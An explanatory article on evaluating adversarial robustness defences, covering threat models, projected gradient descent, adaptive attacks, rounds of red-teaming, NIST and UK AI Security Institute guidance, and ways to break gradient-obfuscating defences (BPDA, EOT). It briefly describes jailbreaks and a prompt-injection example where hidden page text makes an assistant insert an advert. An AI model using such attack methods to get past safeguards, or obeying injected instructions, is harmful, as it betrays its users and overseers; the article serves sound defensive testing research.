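# Testing AI defences in rounds, and why most fail against stronger attacks

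## Attacks, defences and what a robustness score means

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI system fail by choosing its inputs. A defence is any change to the model, its training, its prompt or the system around it that is meant to make such attacks fail. Researchers have published both in large numbers since 2013, at first mostly for image classifiers and later for language models. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defence, and attributed much of this to poor testing. Authors attack their own defence, the attack fails, and they publish a good score that mostly reflects how weak the attack was.

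### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within a stated limit so that the model gets it wrong. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) altered its pixels by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. People can't see the change, but GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, classifies the altered photograph as a gibbon (caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

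Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after making a well-known network label a whole set of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Security researchers found the same kind of weakness in malware detectors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first published in 2013, used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors. The weakness has not gone away. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) claims that it affects most networks of the type long standard in image recognition.

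Language models brought two more kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. For example, a customer might get a bookshop's chatbot to reveal the ending of a novel, which the shop has forbidden, by asking for a bedtime story. A prompt injection hides instructions in data that the model reads, and here the user can be the victim rather than the attacker. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a cake recipe from a web page that contains an instruction, in white type, to recommend a certain brand of flour. If the assistant follows it, the summary will include an advertisement.

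### What the attacker wants, knows, may change and can spend

No classifier is robust against an attacker who can do anything, since she could rewrite its parameters or replace the picture of a panda with one of a real gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what she may change. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim.

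An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The difference matters on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with separate labels for breeds of dog, because an untargeted attack can succeed by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman, which is a minor error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore gave their ImageNet attacks randomly chosen targets, which is a harder task.

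The changes an attacker may make depend on the domain. For images, the common rule is that no pixel's value may change by more than a small amount, written ε. A spammer can replace only a limited number of words before the message loses its point, and Biggio and colleagues let their PDF attacker add content but not remove it. Text typed into a chatbot has no equally natural limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ε rule is a poor match for real threats, but defend it as a minimum because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

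The attacker also has a budget, measured in computing time, queries or hours of human work. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort alongside knowledge and constraints. Evaluators can easily set the budget too low by accident, which makes any defence look good. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of a gradient attack but not 1,000.

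A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, with or without scores. Some researchers also use "grey-box" for access in between and "no-box" for an attacker who cannot even query the model. Biggio and colleagues described a black-box attacker who collects similar data, labels it by querying the target, trains a substitute model on it and attacks the substitute. Inputs that fool the substitute often fool the target too. When Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits against one small network and fed them to another of a different size, the second misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise of a larger average size caused it no errors.

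Most academic tests assume white-box access, because robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box attackers, but not vice versa. To refute a defence's claim, an attack has to stay within the defence's threat model. If the claim covers only changes up to a certain size, a larger change may show that the defence is useless in practice, but it does not refute the claim.

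### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when someone attacks each of them. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker may leave an input unchanged. Attack success rate is the share of attack goals that an attacker achieves under stated rules and a stated budget. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attacker makes it misclassify 54 of those 90, robust accuracy is 36% and the attack success rate, counted over those 90 images, is 60%.

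Researchers on language models mostly report the success rate, which is hard to compare between papers because it depends on how success is counted. An attack that works on 5% of independent tries works at least once in 50 tries about 92% of the time, so one team could correctly report 5% and another 92% for the same attack on the same model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing figures that measure different things.

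### A model small enough to attack by hand

A classifier might have two features with the weights (2, −1). It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. For the input (0.3, 0.2), the total is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, so it answers "yes", which we assume is correct.

An attacker may now move each feature by up to ε. She lowers the score most by decreasing the first feature and increasing the second, both by the full ε, for a total drop of 2ε + ε = 3ε. At ε = 0.1 the score drops by 0.3 to 0.1, and the answer stays the same. At ε = 0.15 it drops by 0.45 to −0.05, and the answer changes. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.4 / 3, or about 0.133.

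Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule for linear models. The most damaging change to an input moves each feature by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With *n* features and weights of average size *m*, this shifts the score by ε*mn*, so the shift grows with the number of features even though no feature moves by more than ε. An image has thousands of features, so many invisible changes add up to a large effect. They tested this attack on a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate rose to 99%.

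An attacker could instead guess, drawing both changes at random between −0.15 and 0.15. The flip happens only in a small region at one corner of the allowed square, and about one draw in 144 lands there. A tester who made 20 draws would miss it 87% of the time and wrongly record the input as robust. Guessing works even less well with more features, because random changes mostly cancel out while aligned ones add up. For a 784-pixel image and weights of equal size, the aligned change moves the score 28 times as far as a typical random one.

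Real networks behave the same way. Szegedy and colleagues found changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) that made a small digit classifier misread every image. Random noise about five times as large made it misread 5% of them. The researchers described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely finds.

### Projected gradient descent

A neural network has no single list of weights from which to read off the worst direction. It does have a gradient, which gives, for each feature, how fast some quantity rises as that feature rises. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for many smaller steps, a method that goes by the name projected gradient descent (PGD). For a per-feature limit the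 update rule is

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

- $x_i$ is the input after *i* steps; $x_0$ is the original or a random point near it.
- $y$ is the correct label.
- $L$ is the attack objective, a function that should be large when the model is wrong. The usual first choice is the loss that training tries to make small.
- $\nabla_{x_i} L$ is the gradient of that objective with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the direction for each feature, up or down.
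- $\alpha$ is the step size.
- $B$ is the set of allowed inputs, here everything within ε of the original in each feature.
- $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves a point that has left $B$ back to the nearest point inside it.

An attack on the two-feature model starts from the original input, with minus the score as its objective, ε = 0.15 and α = 0.05. The first step moves the input to (0.25, 0.25), where the score is 0.25. The second moves it to (0.20, 0.30), where the score is 0.10. The third moves it to (0.15, 0.35), where the score is −0.05 and the answer has flipped. A fourth step would leave the allowed square, so the projection returns the input to (0.15, 0.35).

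If the attacker had stopped after two steps, she would have counted this input as robust. To catch this mistake, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack does better. They also recommend testing with very large changes. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so if a classifier still beats guessing, the attack is broken.

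### Why a test gives only an upper bound

Write $f(x')$ for the model's answer to a changed input. For *n* test inputs, true robust accuracy is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in B_j}\ \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_j]$$

The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $B_j$ contains every allowed version of input *j*. Because of the minimum, the model scores 0 on an input if it gives a wrong answer anywhere in $B_j$. Nobody can try all of $B_j$ for a large network, so a test takes the minimum over the few points its attacks try. That minimum cannot be lower than the minimum over all of $B_j$, so the measured robust accuracy is always at or above the true one. A published robust accuracy of 60% therefore means that the true figure is at most 60%. Conversely, a measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker would achieve within the same rules and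 budget.

The same reasoning applies to combining attacks. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 and 2 out of ten and another breaks images 3 and 4. A table with one row per attack would show 80% accuracy twice, but the model's robust accuracy is at most 60%. Carlini and colleagues therefore want authors to take the worst result for each input before averaging.

You can't tell from the measured figure how far it lies above the true one. Mądry and colleagues offered some evidence that the figure measured with PGD is close. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final values of the objective clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also wrote that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example, and their restarts do not rule out rare, isolated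 points that are far worse.

More test data won't close the gap either. A few thousand samples are enough to estimate ordinary accuracy well because it is an average, but robust accuracy depends on the worst-case input, which an adversary will look for. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

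Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas the defence's author must show that no attack can succeed. However many attacks have failed, only a proof can show this, and such proofs so far cover only narrow conditions.

### Attacks made for the defence

If an author cannot try every attack, her choice of attacks matters a great deal. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs, or a fixed procedure, designed without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete and exploits how it works.

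The two-feature model shows how badly a static test can mislead. Suppose a defender replaces the weights (2, −1) with (−1, 2) and tests the new model on the saved input (0.15, 0.35), which successfully attacked the old one. The original input now scores 0.1 and the saved attack scores 0.55, both correct "yes" answers, so the defence passes. But an attacker who looks at the new weights can cancel the original input's score by raising the first feature and lowering the second by about 0.033 each. The old model required a change of about 0.133 per feature, so the new one is four times as easy to break.

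A defence should be safe even when the attacker knows how it works. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published it in 1883. Carlini and colleagues apply it to AI defences, including those that face only black-box attackers. They allow small secrets, similar to a cryptographic key, provided the defender can easily replace them and the attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input meet these conditions, but a fixed secret vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the actual outputs with the expected ones.

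They accept that the right test depends on its purpose. A company protecting a spam filter whose parameters are hidden from outsiders needs a different test from a team measuring the worst case for a self-driving car. But they see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists, and they consider results against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

Researchers largely came to accept this view. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose developers tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences and got past all of them. Developers had often reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own, so it was a static attack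 against the new defence.

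## How a system is tested in rounds

A tester who wants an adaptive attack seldom finds one at the first try. She attacks, works out why the attack failed, changes it and attacks again. If she succeeds, the defender repairs the system and the work starts over. Published guides differ in the details, but a thorough test runs roughly like this:

1. Fix the threat model.
2. Run known attacks as a sanity check.
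3. Run a generic optimiser, such as PGD, until it converges.
4. Where it fails, find out why.
5. Design an attack for this particular defence.
6. Let other people try.
7. Repair the defence.
8. Attack the repaired version with full knowledge of the repair, and return to step 7 if the attack works.

### A claim that an attack could refute

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a claim precise enough to test: the defence keeps 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the attacker has full white-box access. They also list what a defender might want to keep secret, such as the model's parameters, its training data and the random numbers it draws in use. In a convincing threat model, they say, the attacker knows at least the architecture and the training algorithm, and can query the model. They reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power.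 If an attack on one defence takes a second and an equally successful attack on another takes ten, they say, the second defence is no more robust. That seems right for seconds of computing time, but it is less obvious when an attack takes weeks of skilled human work, which may put off many real attackers.

The claim should also cover the model's accuracy when nobody is attacking, since a system that rejected every input would never make a mistake. For defences that reject suspicious inputs, Carlini and colleagues want a curve showing how much ordinary accuracy the defender loses at each rejection threshold.

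### Known attacks, then a converged optimiser

Known attacks are easy to run, and according to Carlini and colleagues, they have broken an "unfortunately large number" of defences without modification. The tester should first try them on the same model without its defence, where they should succeed nearly every time. If they don't, the attack code probably has a bug.

A tester learns little when a known attack fails against the defended model, because the attack's inventors tuned it on older systems. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed their one-step gradient attack to illustrate a point about why adversarial examples exist, and many defences stop it almost perfectly while remaining open to other attacks. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing only with the attack that the defender used in training, since the model may have learned to resist only that attack. Running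 several nearly identical attacks doesn't help either. PGD and the older "basic iterative method", for instance, differ in little more than PGD's random starting point.

The tester next runs an optimiser until more computation stops helping. To judge this, the tester plots the success rate against the number of steps and continues until the curve flattens. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, the curve for white-box attacks generally flattens within 100 to 1,000 steps. But Carlini and colleagues cite a case that took a million steps, and attacks that use only the model's outputs may need more than 100,000 queries. They also suggest starting from random points near the original input, and report that earlier researchers found ten or more such starts effective.

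A flat curve means that this attack, with this objective and these starting points, is unlikely to find many more adversarial examples. Others may still exist elsewhere in the allowed range. So if an attack fails at this stage, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak, and the tester can't tell which from the success rate alone.

### Telling a robust model from a weak attack

Some of the most useful diagnostic experiments involve switching off parts of the defence. If a defence uses random numbers, the tester can fix them at one value and attack again. If the attack still fails, randomness wasn't the cause, and the attack itself is probably faulty. The tester can also remove the parts meant to protect the model and leave the other changes in place. If the model still looks robust, something that wasn't meant as protection is making the attack fail.

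In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed checking the attack more directly, by planting an adversarial example in the model and seeing whether the attack finds it.

The testers start with one clean image and sample two groups of changed versions, one well inside the allowed range and the other at its edge. They replace only the network's last layer, training a new one to give the clean image and the inner versions one label and the edge versions another. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge version is an adversarial example for the clean image, because it lies within the limit and gets a different label. If no such layer exists, they skip the image. Then they run the original attack on the modified network. If the attack finds nothing here, where adversarial examples certainly exist, its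 failure on the original network gives no reason to believe that network has none.

The planted examples could be too easy to find. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues draw about as many random points as the attack would query and record how often one of them works.

Defences with a detector need an additional test. The detector was built for a different classification task and may rarely flag inputs in the modified one, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The researchers therefore also run a reversed test, in which the attack must find an input that the detector flags. Passing both tests shows that the attack takes the detector into account.

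Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluations of thirteen peer-reviewed defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences. For the other two, Zimmermann and colleagues found serious problems in the evaluation code and broke the defences with stronger attacks. The stronger attacks that broke these defences passed the test, which suggests that it separates weak attacks from adequate ones.

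They compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mistake in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, but it removes the reason to believe it. Similarly, a defence may be sound even if the attack used to evaluate it fails the test. Nor does passing the test show that the defence is sound, because the original model's adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones. The method also needs a classifier whose final stage the tester can replace, which may be impossible for some designs, such as classifiers built on generative models.

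### Designing an attack for the defence

Tramèr and colleagues wrote up their attacks on thirteen defences to teach readers how to develop such attacks. They suspected that earlier papers had contributed to weak testing of defences by describing only the attack that finally worked. A defender who reads such a paper learns the attack but not how anyone thought of it, so she is likely to copy it. They therefore described their work in the order they did it, starting with their first guesses.

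The researchers first read each paper, and then its source code, for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable. They turned each suspicion into a hypothesis they could test. In most cases they then wrote a new attack objective on which gradient descent had a chance of succeeding, chose a method to optimise it, and used what they learned from the attempt to revise the objective and the method.

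Tramèr and colleagues used only techniques already in the literature, so the defence teams could have built the same attacks themselves. Before publishing, they contacted all the teams, and all but one replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. They had picked the thirteen defences from papers at leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole field. But they chose the defences before they knew the outcomes and reported every case.

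All thirteen attacks were designed to be simple. Each was simpler than the adaptive attack that the defence's authors had tried, and stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent. This helps because when a simple attack fails, the tester has few places to look for the fault. If she combines five terms in one objective, she may spend days finding out which of them is causing the problem.

For seven of the thirteen defences, keeping the attack simple meant attacking the whole defence at once. If a system smooths an image before classifying it, for example, the tester should compute the gradient through the smoothing and the classifier together, because changes designed against the classifier alone may not survive the smoothing.

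Other defences combined many components in complicated ways. For these, Tramèr and colleagues looked for the component the others depended on, and often found that defeating one or two components was enough to break the whole defence. This approach helped with six defences.

Changing the attack's objective helped against six defences, including some of those already mentioned. It can be easier to push an input towards a particular wrong label than just away from the right one. To get past detectors, the researchers often took an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its representation at some inner layer of the network resembled that image's. This left little unusual internal activity for a detector to flag. They also checked that a higher value of the objective meant a better attack, since even a perfect optimiser fails with the wrong objective.

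The researchers changed the optimiser in five cases. Even a tester with full access to a model may do better with a method that uses only the model's outputs, if the objective is hard to differentiate. Their last theme is that adversarial training on weak attacks will not make a model resist stronger ones.

No theme applied to more than seven of the defences, which supports the team's view that no single strategy would have been enough to break them all. The team also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, but that is a much broader claim, and thirteen hand-designed attacks can't establish it.

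### Letting other people try

Someone who has spent months building a defence is badly placed to break it. Carlini and colleagues tell authors to change their frame of mind completely once they finish the design, and quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". It also helps to bring in people who have nothing to lose if the defence fails.

Outsiders need a defence's code and trained model to test it. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as attacking them. They also estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, one set out to re-test existing ones. Such a paper can cover a dozen defences, but its authors choose which. Many defences probably never get a serious outside attack, so their survival isn't evidence that they are strong.

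Companies that run AI products can pay outsiders to examine them. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a February 2025 guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends using third parties either to gather evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. It mentions red-teaming organisations and bug-bounty platforms, which pay people who report flaws. The Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have since backed public programmes for reporting ways past AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they warned that sorting and managing the reports could take considerable effort, and that developers should have basic security in place first.

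### The repair and the attack on the repair

The two-feature model from the previous section had the weights (2, −1) and answered "yes" to the input (0.3, 0.2). With changes of up to 0.15 per feature, PGD reached (0.15, 0.35) and flipped the answer. Suppose the defender adds a filter that rejects any input whose second feature exceeds its first by more than 0.18. The difference at (0.15, 0.35) is 0.20, so the filter rejects this point. When she runs PGD again with the same settings, it ends at the same point and the filter rejects it again, so she reports that the repair works.

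An attacker who knows about the filter stops a little earlier, at (0.15, 0.32). The difference is now 0.17, so the filter accepts the input. The score is 2 × 0.15 − 0.32 = −0.02, so the model answers "no". The defender could lower the filter's threshold to 0.12, which would protect this input, because any change within the limit that flips the answer produces a difference of at least 0.15. But the filter would also reject every harmless input whose second feature exceeds its first by more than 0.12.

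Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack on a modified defence as one that uses knowledge of the *new* version. They compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. Machine-learning researchers set part of their data aside and don't look at it while building a model. If they adjusted the model until it did well on those examples, a good score would partly reflect the adjusting. Similarly, if a defender changes her design during development until an attack fails, she learns little from its failure about other attacks.

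Reusing the attack that broke the last defence isn't enough. Its inventors designed it around a particular weakness, and whoever builds the next defence has usually read their paper and removed that weakness. Carlini and colleagues do recommend trying attacks similar to those that defeated earlier, related defences. These belong among the known attacks at the start of the test, but they can't replace an attack designed after the defence is complete.

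A final attack, like a test set, also stops being an independent test once the defender has used its results to repair the system. The attack is then part of development, and the repaired system needs a new final attack. Test data are a random sample, so a researcher can calculate how far the score is likely to be from the truth. A final attack doesn't allow this calculation, because attacks aren't drawn at random from all possible attacks and the result depends on the attacker's skill.

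### Combining attacks and counting attempts

By this stage the tester has results from several attacks and, as before, counts an input as robust only if it survives all of them. If attack A beats inputs 1 to 4 out of ten and attack B beats inputs 4 to 7, only three inputs survive, so robust accuracy is at most 30%, although each attack alone would suggest 60%. For a set of attacks $A$ and $n$ inputs, the combined figure is

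$$R_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \min_{a \in A}\ \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_j)) = y_j]$$

where $a(x_j)$ is the changed input that attack $a$ produces from $x_j$. Simply adding up the failures would count input 4 twice and give 20%, which is too low.

The calculation also shows how many newly broken inputs each attack adds. B adds three. A third attack that beat inputs 2, 3 and 4 would add none, although its 30% success rate might look respectable in a table. Carlini and colleagues point out that the calculation also makes defences easier to compare. Authors sometimes report that one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y, which leaves the reader with no way to rank them. Taking the worst result for each input gives each defence a single figure, which the reader can compare as long as the threat model is the same.

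It is fair to credit a white-box attacker with the best of several attacks, because she can try them all on her own copy and use whichever works. Someone attacking a live chatbot has to send every attempt to the developer, who may notice and close her account, so the number of attempts matters too.

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

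$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try has a *p* = 1% chance of success, an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 tries 63% of the time, and at least once in 300 tries 95% of the time. This is why the same attack can have a 5% success rate in one paper and 92% in another.

The average success rate per try is not enough to predict these figures. Suppose half the inputs have *p* = 0 and half have *p* = 2%. The average is still 1%, but after 100 tries on each input the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of them, and she can never exceed 50%. The average alone can't distinguish this system from one in which the attacker eventually succeeds on every input, so the tester has to attack each input many times and record its results separately.

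Real attempts are often not independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating that input doesn't change the result. An attacker who learns from her failures will do better than the formula predicts.

An attack on a randomised classifier might succeed once by chance. Against some of these classifiers, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model got the changed input wrong in all ten runs. This rule is sensible for showing beyond doubt that a defence is broken, but it would understate the danger from a jailbreak, where the attacker may need only one success.

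### Published guidance

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide contains a long checklist, which they warn readers not to follow mindlessly. They call the items neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete test. Some useless defences would probably pass all of them, and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not. They included each item because they knew of evaluations whose flaw it would have revealed, and they expected the common mistakes to change. Much of the list is about images and gradients, but some of it applies anywhere, such as the advice to quote an earlier defence's accuracy under the strongest known attack. If a defence was published with a claimed accuracy of 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, a new paper should use 80% in its comparison.

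*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also covers language models. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues say that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, because a defence should be judged by how it holds up against unforeseen attacks. They add that this is difficult and slow, so evaluations are often less rigorous than they should be, and defences that looked very powerful soon turn out not to be.

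In voluntary guidance from NIST, Vassilev and colleagues ask researchers to measure robustness together with other properties, such as accuracy, and to plot them against each other. A new defence that is more robust than an old one but less accurate isn't necessarily an improvement. Vassilev and colleagues also complain that results from different papers routinely can't be compared, because the papers rest on different assumptions and there are too few reliable benchmarks.

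The UK AI Security Institute addresses a different reader, a company that has to decide whether the protections around its model are good enough. It recommends five steps:

- State what the safeguards must achieve, for example to stop users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model, and against whom.
- List the safeguards. They may block harmful behaviour, keep certain people out altogether, or keep the other protections effective over time.
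- Gather and document evidence that they work.
- Plan regular reassessments.
- Decide whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, ideally with outside review.

The Institute accepts several sorts of evidence, including red-teaming and tests on existing datasets. Red-teaming deserves much more weight because the testers can respond to what they see. A dataset of old jailbreaks is a static attack, and a developer can pass the test by training on the dataset.

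Carlini and colleagues mostly had a single model in mind. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues that red-teamers of language models should put the safety of the whole system ahead of the model's robustness, and should work from realistic threat models and the product's own safety specifications. This makes sense for a company with limited time, because a filter may catch most of the bad outputs from a model that is easy to fool. But "realistic" can easily come to mean "like the attacks we have already seen", and a tester who uses it that way is running a static test again.

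### When a tester may stop

A tester who only wants to refute a claim can stop after one successful attack within the threat model. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, wanted to show that the published figures were too high, not to push every model's accuracy to zero. Their own figures are therefore also upper bounds, and a later attack could lower them.

Stopping after a string of failed attacks is harder to justify. At a minimum, the success curve should be flat, and doubling the number of steps should make no difference. The attack should find planted adversarial examples, and attacks of a different design should no longer break any new inputs. The tester should also have run out of ideas about why the defence might fail, though a tester with few ideas will reach that point sooner.

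If *n* independent tries at one goal have all failed, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success probabilities above about 3/*n*. After 300 failures, a 1% chance of success per try is still barely plausible, and at that rate an attacker with 100 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 5% chance of success, the tester would need about 58,000 failures in a row. Even then, the result covers only the procedure the tester repeated, and a better attack would have its own success probability.

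Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. This implies that testing alone is not enough. They still consider testing before release worthwhile, because it can block many routes of attack and make success too hard for likely attackers. They suggest that organisations facing serious risks may also need other measures.

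Testers could instead decide when to stop based on how much effort an attack takes. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, is meant to connect tests of safeguards with real decisions. The accompanying paper by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, follows a hypothetical developer whose red team estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer enters this estimate into an "uplift model" to calculate how much these obstacles would discourage misuse in practice. The developer could stop testing when the estimated risk is low enough to release the system.

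This is a more useful target than "no attack works", which a developer could never confirm by testing. But like robust accuracy, the estimate of effort can overstate a defence's strength and not understate it. If a red team gets in after 50 hours, an equally skilled attacker with the same access needs at most 50 hours. A better attacker may need five, and someone who finds the method online may need a few minutes.

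The AI Security Institute also suggests testing components separately and combining the results, because testing everything at once is often impractical. The combined result depends on whether the components fail on the same inputs. Suppose a model refuses 90% of attacks and a filter stops 90%. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get through, but if they fail on the same inputs, 10% do. A capable attacker will look for inputs that defeat both, so a developer who tests the parts separately should also attack the complete system at least once.

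Whichever rule the tester uses, she should finish with an attack, because a repair made at the end would be untested. The result also goes out of date as new jailbreaks appear after release, so the Institute wants the developer to plan later tests before deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient.

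## Defences that hide the gradient from the attacker

PGD and similar attacks follow the slope of the attack objective at the current input. If the objective is flat there, or if its slope has little to do with what happens slightly further away, the attack stops moving or moves without making progress, even when there are adversarial examples well within the perturbation limit. A defender can therefore beat PGD either by removing the adversarial examples or by making the slope useless to the attack while leaving the examples in place.

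### Defensive distillation

The first clear case was defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues presented in 2016. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, known as a logit, and converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is a "temperature", normally 1, and a higher value pushes the probabilities closer together. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, say 100. She then trains a second network at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels, and deploys it with the temperature set back to 1. On handwritten digits, this cut the success rate of an existing attack from about 95% to under 0.5%.

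Carlini and David Wagner broke defensive distillation in two papers, published in 2016 and 2017. To give moderate probabilities at a temperature of 100, a network needs logits about 100 times as large as usual, and they stay that large when the defender resets the temperature to 1. Suppose the top two logits differ by 1,000. The runner-up's probability is then about exp(−1000), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0, so the top class gets a probability of exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the gap between that probability and 1, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

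The logits still change smoothly with the input. Carlini and Wagner first undid the defence by dividing the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax. In a later paper, they built their attack objective directly from the gap between logits, and their attacks succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient and the attack for each

Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily deprives an attacker of useful gradients. They distinguish three kinds and give an attack for each.

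**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that nobody can usefully differentiate, such as rounding, or because it causes numerical errors. A typical defence of this kind cleans up an image with a function $g$ before passing it to an ordinary classifier $f$. The cleaned image looks much like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$, and an attacker can pretend that $g$ changes nothing when she computes the gradient. This is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA):

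$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

At each step, the attacker

1. runs the current input $\hat{x}$ through the real $g$;
2. computes the gradient of $f$ at the cleaned image $g(\hat{x})$;
3. uses that gradient to change $\hat{x}$ itself, and projects back into the allowed range.

If the defender of the two-feature model with weights (2, −1) rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before classifying, tiny changes to the input (0.3, 0.2) vanish, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the input. BPDA instead uses the classifier's own gradient, (2, −1). With ε = 0.16 and a step size of 0.08, the first step leads to (0.22, 0.28), which rounds to (0.2, 0.3) and scores 0.1. The second leads to (0.14, 0.36), which rounds to (0.1, 0.4) and scores −0.2, so the answer flips. Rounding helps a little, since the attacker needs to change each feature by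 about 0.15 instead of 0.133, but testing with PGD alone would have suggested that the model was unbreakable.

If the step that blocks the gradient changes its input substantially, the attacker computes the gradient using another smooth function that resembles it. For example, "thermometer encoding" turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.67. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a steady ramp, but only when computing the gradient. They found that also using the smooth substitute in the forward calculation made the attack much weaker or useless, because the attacker is then attacking a different model. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each step is slightly wrong.

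**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use fresh random numbers each time they classify an input. A gradient from one run reflects that run's random numbers as well as the model. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages them out. If the defence applies a random change $t$ to the input, the attacker works on the average output, whose gradient equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\,[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\,[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

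Here $T$ is the distribution of random changes, not the temperature. At each step the attacker draws $n$ new changes from $T$, computes the gradient through each one and the classifier together, and updates the input using the average gradient.

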